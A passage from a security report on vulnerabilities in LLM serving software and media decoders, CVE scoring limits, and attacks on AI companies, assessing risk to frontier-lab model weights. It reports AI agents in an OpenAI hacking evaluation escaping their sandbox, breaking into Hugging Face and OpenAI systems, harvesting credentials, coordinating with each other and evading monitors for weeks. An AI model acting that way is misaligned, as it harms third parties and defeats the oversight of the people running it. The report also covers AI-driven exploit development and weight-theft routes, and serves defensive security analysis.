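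Most of the flaws that allow code execution can be exploited only if an optional feature is in use and the attacker has access to the internal network. This is reassuring for someone who runs a small model on one machine, but a company with a very large model has to spread the work over many machines and so needs some version of these features. Even if it uses different software, its machines still have to exchange data quickly without trusting every message.

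An attacker who is already on the internal network, for instance through an unimportant machine, could use one of these flaws to turn a minor break-in into control of an inference server. The flaws are poor evidence that an outsider could break in directly.

### What CVE counts and scores cannot show

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic recent count. It covers 295 security advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026 and that mention language models or related software. About two thirds were rated high or critical. The most common weaknesses were code injection (24 cases), command injection (22) and unsafe deserialization (22). The researchers found no evidence of programming weaknesses specific to language models. This is fairly good news for defenders, who already have tools and coding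 rules for the familiar kinds.

However, the count covers much more than model servers, including chatbots, tools for building AI agents and databases that store text for models. The researchers found the advisories through a keyword search, then checked them by hand and found that 35 concerned software unrelated to language models. GitHub's records have no field that marks a flaw as AI-related, so a different list of keywords would have produced a different total.

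A project may have few published flaws because nobody has looked for them. Dong and colleagues built InfraScope, a system of AI agents that takes known flaws and searches other projects for variants. They ran it on 20 repositories and found more than 20 vulnerabilities. The developers had acknowledged 11 of these when the paper appeared, and only four had CVE identifiers. Popular projects get more scrutiny, so vLLM's long list of CVEs partly reflects how many people use and examine it, and an obscure engine with no CVEs could easily be less secure.

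Some known problems never get a CVE identifier. Oligo complains that the unfixed flaws in Sarathi-Serve and SGLang had none when it published, so anyone who checked only the CVE list would have missed them. But not every report is correct. The day before JFrog disclosed the LMCache flaw, one GitHub user filed six other reports about LMCache, including one claiming that customers could read one another's cached data. As of 7 October the maintainers had confirmed none of them, and there is no good way to handle such cases in a count.

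Other flaws get two identifiers. The vLLM flaw that overrode the operator's setting became public in late March 2026 as CVE-2026-27893. Lutra Security's *Hardcoded trust_remote_code=True in vllm-project/vllm Bypasses User Security Control* (2026) shows that huntr, a platform that pays people for finding flaws in AI software, published it again on 28 May as CVE-2026-4944. A count of vLLM's CVEs would therefore include this flaw twice.

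The date a flaw is disclosed can also mislead readers about when operators were at risk. Ferris reported vLLM's memory-exhaustion flaw on 26 October 2026 and gave version 0.25.0 as the fix. But version 0.30.0 had already come out on 22 September, so operators who kept up to date were protected before the report. Conversely, Shifat and colleagues cite earlier research on Python packages, which found that vulnerabilities often took more than three years to surface, longer than much of today's serving software has existed, and that over half had no fix when they were disclosed.

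A flaw's CVSS base score describes its severity in a reasonable worst case, where the operator has set up the software in a vulnerable way. JFrog's score of 9.8 for LMCache applies to a server that other machines can reach, and Orca notes that its two scores of 9.8 apply only when the affected feature is on. A score of 9.8 therefore does not mean that most installations are in serious danger, since some have the feature switched off and others are behind a firewall.

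Raters also describe similar situations differently. OSV's *GHSA-x3m8-f7g5-qhm7* (2025) covers unsafe deserialization in vLLM when an operator uses Mooncake, a system for moving the key-value cache between machines. Raters assumed that the attacker is on a nearby network and already has some privileges. For the SGLang and LMCache flaws, they assumed an attacker anywhere on the network with no privileges, although those flaws are also in connections that belong on an internal network. The Hacker News lists two scores for the original Llama Stack flaw, 6.3 (medium) and 9.3 (critical).

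The newest version of CVSS has a field for special conditions that an attack requires, but it can have very little effect on the score. The SGLang debugging flaw is rated as having such a condition, since the operator must have opened the port, and scores 9.2. The November llama.cpp flaw is rated as having none, even though that component is optional too, and scores 9.3. The two ratings are otherwise identical.

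CVSS also doesn't measure how much a flaw would help a thief steal model weights, which is what matters most to a frontier lab. A flaw gets the highest confidentiality rating if it exposes highly sensitive data on the affected system, whether that data is a few passwords or hundreds of gigabytes of weights.

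## Flaws in the code that decodes images, audio and video

An attacker must already be on the operator's internal network to use most of the flaws described so far. Media decoders are more exposed, because any customer can send a file to a model that accepts images, audio or video. A gateway that checks passwords and request rates will let the file through, since reading such files is part of the service.

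Decoding is also harder to do safely than most of the work a server does on a request. A media file holds compressed data and the information needed to rebuild the original, such as its width, height and the length of each section. The decoder sets aside memory based on the sizes the file declares, then fills it. If the file supplies more data than it declared, a decoder that doesn't check for this writes past the end of that memory. Programmers call this a buffer overflow, or a heap overflow if it happens in the heap, the pool of memory a program draws on while it runs. An attacker who chooses the overflowing data can sometimes make the program run the attacker's instructions.

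Most common decoders are written in C or C++, because decoding has to be fast and much of the code is 15 or more years old. Neither language automatically checks that a write stays within bounds. Few developers write their own decoders, so browsers, phones and model servers share a small number of libraries. vLLM opens images with Pillow, a Python library that relies on several C libraries, and has opened video with OpenCV, which contains a copy of the media library FFmpeg. But because these libraries are shared, many people test them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, call FFmpeg one of the most thoroughly tested software projects in the world.

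### The video flaw in vLLM

The clearest public example in a model server is CVE-2026-22778, which the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published on 2 February 2026. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, the flaw affected vLLM from version 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1. When vLLM received an image it couldn't read, its error message revealed an address in the server's memory. An attacker could combine this leak with a second flaw, a heap overflow in the decoder for JPEG 2000 images in the copy of FFmpeg that came with OpenCV.

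The address mattered because operating systems place a program's data at unpredictable positions in memory, a defence called address space layout randomisation. An attacker usually has to know these positions to exploit an overflow. A wrong guess tends to crash the program, which makes the attempt fail and can alert the defender. According to NVD, the leak reduced the possibilities from about four billion to about eight.

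By combining both flaws, an attacker could run code on the server without logging in. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) gives the combination a score of 9.8. vLLM doesn't require a password by default, and switching on its own password check didn't prevent the attack. An attacker couldn't run code this way on a server that wasn't serving a video model, although a server for text and still images might have leaked an address.

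Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* lists three of the company's AI products as potentially affected and offers no workaround, so customers had to update. It also identifies the decoder flaw as CVE-2025-9951. MITRE's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025), the official record, appeared on 9 September 2025, nearly five months before the vLLM advisory, and lists every FFmpeg version before 8.0 as affected. vLLM's developers had not written the faulty decoder, and an operator who followed only vLLM's advisories would have had no warning that the server contained it.

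Fixes to a shared library can take a long time to reach everyone. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) lists a fix for version 24.04 of the operating system, but marks 18.04, 20.04 and 22.04 as "Ignored backport too intrusive", meaning that Ubuntu's developers thought adapting the fix to the older code would change too much. An operator who installed a corrected FFmpeg through the operating system could still have run the flawed decoder, because OpenCV includes its own copy of FFmpeg.

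The score of 9.8 covers the two flaws together. NVD classifies the vLLM flaw only as a leak of sensitive information, while GitLab also lists the heap overflow. The leak alone would presumably have scored far lower. As with the Triton chain, the separate ratings understate the danger of combining the flaws.

### Multimodal flaws that only stop the service

Several later flaws in vLLM's code for multimodal models, which handle images, audio or video as well as text, were much less serious. In May, OSV's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026) recorded one that a customer could trigger by sending text that imitated vLLM's internal marker for an image, without sending an image. vLLM then looked for data that wasn't there, and the worker process could stop. The flaw had a severity score of 6.5, and version 0.20.0 fixed it.

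CVE-2026-116177, the memory-exhaustion flaw that Ferris reported in October, affected vLLM versions 0.10.2 to 0.24 and scored 7.5. Pillow limits the size of the images it will open, partly so that a small compressed file can't expand until it fills the server's memory. vLLM's code for the Nemotron-VL models changed that limit for the whole program. Ferris thinks the score understates the disruption this can cause, because accelerator servers are expensive to restart and often can't resume interrupted work cleanly. That point about disruption is reasonable, but the flaw doesn't give an attacker access to the weights.

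Raters gave both flaws the highest rating for loss of service and a rating of "none" for loss of confidentiality, so the Nemotron-VL flaw's higher score doesn't mean it does more damage. The first flaw scored lower because raters assumed the attacker needed an ordinary account, although its description says no login was necessary.

Other cases follow the same pattern. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-22773* (2026) describes a tiny image with ambiguous dimensions that shut down servers running models with the Idefics3 vision component. In Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5497*, a request with too many video frames uses up the server's memory. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55646* (2026) reports that vLLM read an uploaded audio recording into memory in full before checking whether it was over the size limit.

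One flaw affects the model's answers instead. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12491* (2026), vLLM mishandled information about an image's orientation and transparency, so the model could misread the image. A person opening the same file might see something different. This could matter to a company that uses a model to screen images, but the flaw doesn't give an attacker control of the server, and its severity score was only 4.8.

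The word "multimodal" in an advisory is therefore a poor guide to severity. CVE-2026-22778 was so dangerous because of a memory-safety flaw in a C library. The other flaws are mostly mistakes in vLLM's Python code, which normally stops with an error or runs out of memory before it overwrites anything an attacker could use.

### Media flaws in attacks on phones

Attackers have been using media files against phones for longer than against model servers. A messaging app, like an inference server, opens files from strangers without a person deciding whether to trust them.

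In July 2015, the security company Zimperium announced flaws in Stagefright, the library Android used to play media. An attacker could send a video in a multimedia message, and on many phones the attack would work before the owner opened the message. Zimperium estimated that 950 million devices were vulnerable. Google had fixes, but phone makers were slow to pass them on, and many older phones never got them. Google began monthly security updates as a result, and later split Android's media code into several processes with fewer permissions. In early 2017, Google said it still knew of no confirmed attack using the flaws. Stagefright is good evidence that decoders can be dangerously exposed and that fixes can be slow to reach users, but not that attackers exploit the flaws.

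Two later cases provide that evidence. In 2021, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found an iMessage exploit on a Saudi activist's phone and attributed it to NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments. The exploit used a flaw in Apple's code for decoding JBIG2, an old image format used mainly for scanned documents, and it worked without the victim tapping anything. Citizen Lab believed it had been in use since at least February, and Apple fixed the flaw on 13 September. Google's Project Zero, which studies zero-days, considered the exploit one of the most technically sophisticated it had seen. Apple had recently started opening most incoming message content in an isolated process, but the vulnerable decoding happened outside it.

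In September 2023, Citizen Lab found another NSO exploit on the phone of an employee of a Washington-based civil society organisation. Apple released fixes on 7 September. Four days later, Google fixed a flaw in libwebp, the library that decodes WebP images in Chrome, and said that an exploit for it existed in the wild. Apple's security team and Citizen Lab had reported the flaw, and outside researchers concluded that it was probably the one used in the iPhone attack. Many other programs contained libwebp and had to be updated too, including Pillow, the library that vLLM now uses to open images.

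Governments and the companies that supply them evidently consider media flaws worth a lot of money and effort. They look for flaws in formats that most people have forgotten, and they can keep a working exploit secret for months. RAND's higher attacker categories cover people with this kind of ability.

It is less clear how well this experience carries over to AI labs. Someone attacking a phone can practise on an identical one, and one exploit works against many targets. A frontier lab's serving stack is private, so an outsider can't rehearse on an exact copy, and a failed attempt may leave a crash report linked to a customer account. But if the lab uses a standard copy of FFmpeg or Pillow, the attacker can still study the decoder on their own computer.

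### AI tools that search media libraries for bugs

Finding a new flaw in a well-tested decoder used to take rare skill or a lot of computing time, but AI tools have made it much easier.

Google's bug-hunting agent, Big Sleep, reported a series of FFmpeg flaws in 2025. One was in the decoder for a LucasArts video format. According to the Linux news site It's FOSS, the flaw affected the first 10 to 20 frames of *Rebel Assault II*, a 1995 game. Hardly anyone needs this decoder, but FFmpeg normally works out a file's format from its contents. A server that expects only modern video may therefore still open an obsolete format, unless somebody has removed or disabled the decoder for it.

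In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic reported vulnerabilities found by the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. They had many copies of the model search for vulnerabilities, each starting from a different source file. They began with the files ranked most likely to contain vulnerabilities, such as those that process raw data from the internet. They confirmed the results with a separate tool that detects memory errors, and had seen no false positives from that tool.

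In FFmpeg, the model found a flaw in the decoder for H.264, one of the most common video formats. The mistake dated from 2003 and became a vulnerability when developers reorganised the code in 2010. Fuzzers and human reviewers had missed it ever since. Carlini and colleagues did not consider the flaw critical, because it allows only a few bytes to be written outside the intended memory and would be hard to turn into a working exploit. Over several hundred runs on FFmpeg, which cost about $10,000, the model also found other flaws, including some in the code for H.265 and AV1, two newer video formats. FFmpeg 8.1 fixed three of these, and many more were still going through disclosure.

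Anthropic has published separate reports on some of its findings. *ANT-2026-NGTJ413W · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* describes a heap overflow in an audio decoder. *ANT-2026-4YJK1P9J · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* describes a flaw in the code that reads one type of video file. Ada Logics, an outside security firm, confirmed the video flaw and rated its severity high, and FFmpeg's developers fixed it by changing one line.

A cheaper search followed in June. The Hacker News (2026) reported that an AI agent from the security start-up depthfirst had examined FFmpeg's roughly 1.5 million lines of C and found 21 new flaws for about $1,000. Each came with a file that reproduced it. Several were 15 to 20 years old, and one dated from 2003. Most were overflows in the code that parses media files, the same broad class as the decoder flaw in the vLLM case.

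In RAND's scheme, an amateur attacker spends at most $1,000 on a whole operation. But finding a flaw is only part of an attack, and many overflows never become reliable exploits. Models are also getting better at writing exploits. Carlini and colleagues had an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, try to write exploits for flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, they got 181 working exploits.

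Anthropic at first released Mythos Preview only to selected partners, but this kind of search doesn't require it. In *FFmpeg H.264 decoder slice table sentinel collision*, tosanjay notes that several teams soon rediscovered the same H.264 flaw with their own AI tools. The result is less impressive because Anthropic had already published its report, and a flaw is much easier to find when you know it exists.

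APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) is stronger evidence. It describes a researcher who found previously unknown flaws in widely used software with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1. The researcher gives much of the credit to the software that organised the models' work. Anyone can download GLM 5.1's weights, so an attacker could probably search a media-decoding library for flaws without access to a restricted model and without any AI company seeing the queries.

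Defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws, but a server remains exposed until it is updated. The Hacker News points out that checking reports, releasing fixes and getting people to install them have not become easier in the way that finding flaws has, and that much of this work falls to volunteers. Copies of FFmpeg are also scattered through Python packages, container images and appliances.

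Attackers can learn roughly where a flaw is from its published fix. In a February 2026 study that The Hacker News mentions, an AI agent reproduced more than half of 100 known Linux kernel flaws. The kernel is not a media library, but the result suggests that nearly five months is much too long between a decoder flaw's disclosure and a warning to vLLM's users.

### From the decoder to the weights

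Red Hat says exploiting CVE-2026-22778 leads to full compromise of the affected system, and GitLab says the attacker can run any command on the server. None of the advisories for this flaw describes stealing a model. Whether the attack exposes the weights depends on where the decoding happens.

In the simplest arrangement, which many small tools use, a single program decodes the picture and runs the model. An attacker who takes over the decoder then controls a program that already has access to the weights.

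vLLM's separate processes add little protection in an ordinary installation. One command starts them all under the same user account, so an attacker who controls the API server can probably read the weight files too. A container around the whole installation doesn't help with this, because the weights are inside it. The raters marked the flaw's scope as "unchanged", which means roughly that it doesn't by itself let an attacker out of such a boundary. For theft of the weights, the attacker may not need to get out until it is time to send the data somewhere.

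Decoding on a separate machine makes an attack considerably harder if the link to the engine is safe, which SGLang's was not. The engine still has to process the decoded picture, and the Idefics3 crash shows that an image can make this step fail. But a grid of pixels is much simpler to check than a compressed file, so the remaining risk should be much smaller.

Decoding media on a separate machine does little to protect the weights if that machine can reach the storage that holds them. A decoding machine that fetches videos from links, as vLLM did, also needs an outgoing internet connection, which an intruder could try to use to send data out. An operator can avoid this by having another machine fetch the files or by accepting only direct uploads.

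Frontier labs have said little publicly about where they decode customers' files. If a lab decodes them in a tightly restricted service with no access to the weights, a flaw like CVE-2026-22778 would give an attacker other customers' uploads and a starting point for a second attack. If the decoder runs under an account that can read the weights, one malicious video could give an outsider most of the access needed to obtain them.

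## What attackers have done with these flaws

At least one attacker has broken into an AI company through a flaw in an inference engine. Others have attacked related software, such as tools that process datasets or manage models. In publicly known cases, the attackers mostly wanted credentials, data or computing power. No public report appears to confirm that an intruder has copied a frontier lab's weights.

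### NEAR AI, November 2026

The SGLang flaw at NEAR AI let an intruder run code on one inference server. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder then moved from that server into other parts of the company's infrastructure, where most of the known losses occurred.

One of the systems the intruder reached supported Private Chat, a product NEAR AI had already deprecated. The intruder downloaded account details for about 100 users, including names, email addresses and, for some accounts, plans and balances. The intruder also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older version of NEAR AI's agent service. NEAR AI revoked two cloud customers' access keys because the keys appeared in exposed logs.

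The intruder could have watched customers' requests on 8 November as the inference server processed them. These included requests in confidential mode, which NEAR AI offers to customers who don't want even the company to see their data. NEAR AI has not said whether the intruder read any. It found no sign that anyone had opened stored Private Chat conversations or uploaded files.

NEAR AI replaced its credentials and fixed the flaw on all its inference servers. Its account is dated 9 November, only a day after the intrusion. The company has not said who the intruder was, how it noticed them, how long they had access, how they reached the flaw or what the flaw's CVE number is.

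Other companies that run SGLang most need to know how the intruder reached the flaw. Most of the SGLang flaws described earlier are in connections that belong on an internal network. If this one was too, NEAR AI may have left such a connection open to outsiders. The case is much more worrying if any customer could have exploited the flaw with an ordinary request. NEAR AI reported the flaw to SGLang's developers, which suggests it thought they didn't know about it.

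The intrusion is weak evidence about weight theft. NEAR AI runs open models, whose weights anyone can download, so the intruder had little reason to copy them.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for much of the AI industry, suffered a larger intrusion in July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset exploited two flaws in how the company processes user uploads and ran code on one of its machines. The attack did not go through a model server, but the risk resembles that of a media decoder, which also processes files supplied by users.

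The attacker took control of the underlying machine, collected credentials and spread into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face could tell that an AI system was carrying out the attack, but not which model it used. Co-founder Clement Delangue said afterwards that the company had suspected a frontier lab because the agent was so sophisticated (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026).

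On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym. The models got out of their isolated test environment and broke in to look for the test's answers. OpenAI had not intended them to do this.

OpenAI described the extent of the intrusion in a technical report published on 26 August. The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets and gained full control of at least one production machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained administrator-level access to one cluster. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. They went from one compromised worker to broad control of several clusters in less than 13 hours.

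Leaked credentials also helped the agents. One agent found credentials belonging to 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. The intrusion combined software flaws with other people's credentials, which RAND had said attackers can often do.

Customers seem to have lost fairly little. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the agents accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests. The agents also read some operational records about searches. The count of five excludes the code, credentials and internal data that the agents took from Hugging Face itself.

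The agents also changed some of Hugging Face's code in a private repository and proposed adding the change to the main version, but nobody accepted the proposal. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and it found nothing wrong when it checked its published software.

Hugging Face's first notice, published three days after the intrusion ended, mentioned a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI's much longer list came out almost six weeks later. NEAR AI's list of losses could also grow.

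### How the two companies noticed

Hugging Face uses language models to sort through security alerts, and a combination of those alerts revealed the intrusion. Its investigators then tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial AI models, but the models refused to process the attacker's commands. The investigators instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, and Hugging Face says the analysis took hours rather than days. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which presumably did not happen over the weekend of the attack.

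OpenAI took much longer to understand what its agents were doing. In late May, an internal team saw some of them getting unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

A week later, the agents overloaded an internal server that supplied them with software packages. Responders found that someone had taken control of the server, and they rebuilt it. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI did not connect the agents with the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public. OpenAI believes the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging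 Face.

The agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network. By 19 July they had administrator access to a cluster that supported OpenAI's virtual machine environments, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They had exploited a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel and several flaws in the package server, including server-side request forgery and unsafe deserialization. Flaws of these last two types also occur in model servers, but none of the flaws OpenAI describes was in an inference engine.

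OpenAI says the incident did not affect customers' data or its products, and it reports no theft of weights. However, its agents obtained credentials for the service that stores its cloud systems' secrets. OpenAI doesn't say whether those credentials could have been used to reach the storage that holds its models. It has since tightened access to model weights, so it evidently thought the earlier controls could be improved.

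### Attacks within hours of disclosure

Ordinary attackers quickly try newly published flaws, even in fairly obscure serving software. The example with the best-documented timing is the server-side request forgery flaw in LMDeploy, which an attacker could exploit through the server's normal interface without first getting onto the internal network.

GitHub listed the flaw in its main database on 21 April 2026. Sysdig, a cloud security company, set up a decoy server shortly afterwards. *CVE-2026-33626* (Sysdig, 2026) reports that the first attack on the decoy came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the listing. Nobody had published code for exploiting the flaw, but Sysdig thinks the advisory contained enough detail for an attacker to work out how to do it.

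The attacker could have known about the flaw for longer than this interval suggests, because LMDeploy's project page had carried the advisory since 18 April, about three and a half days before the attack. Others may have tried to exploit the flaw sooner, since Sysdig's decoy could not have recorded attacks from before it existed.

The attacker spent eight minutes on the decoy and tried to obtain cloud credentials, find internal databases and reach administrative functions. They also tried to disconnect servers that share the work of running a model. Because a decoy has no real credentials or customers, this session shows what the attacker wanted and how fast they moved, but not how often such attacks succeed.

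Sysdig points out that servers for this kind of model often have broad permission to read cloud storage, including storage that holds model files and training data. An attacker who obtained such a server's cloud credential might be able to download the weights directly, without running code on the server. A flaw that exposed the credential could therefore be very serious even if it seemed modest in technical terms.

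An operator can reduce this risk by giving the server access only to the files it needs and by limiting which addresses it can contact. Updating promptly also helps, and LMDeploy fixed the flaw in version 0.12.3. But an operator who installs updates once a month would usually be too late to stop an attacker who starts within a day.

Sysdig says it has repeatedly seen attackers move this fast against AI infrastructure, and suspects that language models help them turn advisories into working exploits. It has no direct evidence that this attacker used one. Sysdig sells software for detecting such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the warning, but the timestamps support its main point about speed in this case.

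For many published flaws, including the November flaw in llama.cpp, nobody has noticed any attacks. Attackers may have ignored the llama.cpp flaw, or they may have used it on servers that nobody was monitoring.

### Credentials and free computing power

Attackers have also targeted the software companies use to manage models and spread work across machines. In August 2026, hackers were exploiting a critical flaw in MLflow, a tool for tracking experiments and managing models, to steal credentials and other secrets, as Arghire reported in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (2026). The flaw was another case of server-side request forgery. MLflow often runs beside the serving stack rather than inside it, but credentials stolen from it can still be useful to an attacker.

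Ray, a framework for spreading AI work over many machines, has had a longer-running problem. Its interface for submitting jobs runs the code it receives and did not require a login. Ray's developers disputed that this was a vulnerability because they expected operators to keep the interface on a private network, but many operators left it open to the internet.

Oligo Security reported in March 2024 that attackers had been taking over exposed Ray clusters for about seven months. The attackers mined cryptocurrency on the accelerators and gained access to passwords and keys. In late 2025, Oligo described another campaign, in which attackers used compromised clusters to attack others. vLLM can use Ray to run one model across several machines, so some of these attacks are quite close to the serving stack. The attacks relied more on a dangerous configuration than on a newly discovered bug, and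 attackers could not have reached a properly isolated cluster.

Some attackers want to use the model at its owner's expense, a practice security researchers call LLMjacking. Symantec, a security company, ran a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service and received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most of the senders were looking for usable models, trying stolen access keys or searching for configuration files, according to *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026).

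One group sent the decoy a complete set of instructions for an AI agent to look for new targets, steal databases and credentials, and install cryptocurrency miners. The agent was told to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person. On a real server, the owner would have paid for this work. The attackers would also have been harder to identify, and the company that made the model could not have closed their account.

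LLMjacking often requires no software flaw, because the owner has left the server open or someone has stolen a key. For most criminals, it also makes more sense than copying the weights, because a large model needs expensive accelerators to run and a hijacked server already has them. If the server runs an open model, the weights also have no resale value.

The attackers' goals therefore depend heavily on what the victims have. Most of the servers in these cases probably held nothing as valuable as a frontier model, so the attackers' lack of interest in weights is not very reassuring for a frontier lab. Their frequent searches for credentials are more worrying, because similar credentials at a lab could help an attacker reach its models.

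### Security failures at frontier labs

The publicly known failures at frontier labs mostly involve contractors, accidental publication and access settings. The most serious unauthorised use of a model probably involved Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and gave access to only about 40 organisations because of its hacking ability.

A small group was soon using the model without permission. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for a contractor to Anthropic. The group worked out where to find the model partly by using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group had reportedly used the model continually since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story was published.

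Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. It had no evidence that the access went beyond those systems or affected its own core systems, according to The Next Web. Nobody has reported that the group copied the weights or exploited a bug in Anthropic's inference software. The group appears to have used the model through access intended for someone else. Better serving code would not have stopped a contractor from misusing legitimate access, but stricter checks on who could reach the model might have.

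Anthropic had made other mistakes that spring. Fortune (2026) learned of Mythos before its announcement from draft blog posts in a publicly accessible data store. Anthropic also accidentally exposed nearly 2,000 source code files for about three hours, according to Value The Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*. Source code can help an attacker look for flaws, but neither disclosure involved a break-in.

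The same article describes a mistake at OpenAI that came closer to the serving stack. The model menu in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, briefly offered some subscribers GPT-5.5 and other unreleased models. Developers tried GPT-5.5 before OpenAI removed it, but they could not copy the model.

In March 2023, a bug in software between ChatGPT's users and its model showed some people the titles of other users' conversations. The bug was in an open-source library that ChatGPT used to retrieve cached data. OpenAI said it might also have revealed payment details for 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. The bug was accidental and did not give anyone control of a server, but it shows that a frontier lab can depend on the same kind of shared open-source component as everyone else, and that a flaw in one can affect its customers.

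None of these incidents is a known case of an outsider using a flaw in serving software to take over a frontier lab's inference server. OpenAI's July 2026 intrusion went furthest into a lab's internal systems, and it began with the lab's own models inside a test environment. This record gives some support for spreading a lab's security effort over many routes. But the sample is small, and it is uneven because labs and journalists learn about exposed web pages much more easily than about careful intrusions.

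### No confirmed theft of frontier weights

No company or government appears to have publicly confirmed that an intruder stole a frontier lab's weights, through serving software or by any other route. Weights have leaked, however, after companies shared them. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its first Llama model, and someone posted the weights online about a week later. In January 2024, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French lab Mistral, said an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of one of its older models. In both cases, the people responsible apparently already had access to a copy and did not need to break into a server.

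Rivals can also imitate a model through distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026, US agencies said six AI firms based in China had run large-scale distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. These firms plausibly did not have the weights, since a firm that did would have less need to send so many queries. The campaigns do not rule out weight theft, though, because an intelligence service that had stolen a model might not share it with commercial firms, and a firm that had one lab's weights could still want to learn from another lab's model.

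The lack of confirmed thefts is moderate evidence that ordinary criminals have not stolen model weights. Criminals who stole a famous model would probably try to sell it, demand a ransom or boast about it, and any of these would make the theft more likely to come out. The evidence is weaker for states, because a state that wanted the model for its own research would have good reason to keep quiet, and RAND's experts said that the best-resourced state operations rarely become public.

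A victim might also keep a theft quiet. NEAR AI and Hugging Face both had users to warn about stolen data or credentials. A lab that lost only its weights might have fewer people to notify, and announcing the theft would embarrass the lab and could reveal to the thief what investigators knew.

A lab might also fail to notice an intruder. OpenAI's agents left messages for one another, overloaded a server and created administrator accounts, yet OpenAI took weeks to understand the extent of their activity. A skilled intruder would try to attract much less attention. The size of the weights helps the defender only if the lab monitors its outgoing traffic and someone acts on the alerts.

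## Whether the public record applies to frontier labs

Most of the published flaws are in software that anyone can download, and NEAR AI, the company that lost control of an inference server in November, was running one of these engines. A flaw in vLLM or SGLang is weak evidence about a frontier lab's servers unless the lab uses the same code or makes the same mistakes. vLLM's popularity doesn't show that labs use it, because Majidi and colleagues measured popularity by counting public Python projects on GitHub, and labs don't publish their production systems there.

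### What runs behind the labs' services

At least two developers of leading models have built on a public engine. In August 2024, xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that two engineers had rewritten the company's inference software using SGLang. The Chinese lab DeepSeek wrote in April 2025 that its internal engine was based on an early copy of vLLM that its engineers had since changed heavily. Either company may have replaced the software since then. A modified copy also doesn't receive fixes to the original automatically, so someone has to read each vLLM advisory and check whether the copy has the same flaw.

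Anthropic runs Claude on chips from NVIDIA, Google and Amazon. Each kind of chip needs its own drivers and compiler, the program that translates a model's calculations into instructions for the chip. In September 2025, Anthropic said that some of Claude's replies had got worse partly because of a hidden bug in the compiler for Google's chips. The bug shows that Claude depends on code Anthropic didn't write, though it was an accident and not a security flaw. Outsiders may soon be able to study more of this code, because Amazon plans to publish the source code of its compiler and much of the related software, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

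Other companies also own many of the machines. SemiAnalysis believed in 2025 that Google Cloud handled most of Claude's inference. Albergotti reported in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (2025) that Claude was running that October on a million of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips in three US states, and that most of the chips were used for inference. Microsoft began offering Claude that November. Anthropic is now also building its own data centres and renting "bare-metal" machines, on which the customer installs all the software.

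OpenAI will share some of this infrastructure. daily.dev's *An exclusive tour of Amazon's Trainium lab* mentions a $50 billion deal under which Amazon will supply OpenAI with two gigawatts of Trainium computing capacity. A serious flaw in Amazon's drivers could then affect both labs.

None of this shows which library Anthropic or OpenAI uses to open a customer's photograph, how quickly staff update it, or whether the program that runs it can read the model weights. Those details matter more to an outside attacker than the name of the inference engine. This section does not cover how Google DeepMind, Meta or the other Chinese labs serve their models.

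### Reasons to expect fewer flaws at a lab

The best reason to doubt that the public record applies to frontier labs is that outsiders can't reach most of the places where researchers have found flaws. The flaws that let an attacker run code in vLLM, SGLang and LMCache were mostly in connections between the operator's own machines. A lab's customer has to log in and send requests through a gateway, and a competent security team would not leave an internal port open to the internet. An attacker who sends suspicious requests may also lose the account and leave evidence.

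Labs can also afford to hire people to look for mistakes. In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The company scanned the outside software it used, required cryptographic signatures on changes to its most sensitive code, and hired outsiders to attack its systems. SGLang's maintainers never answered CERT/CC's reports of two critical flaws, whereas a lab would at least have someone responsible for reading such reports.

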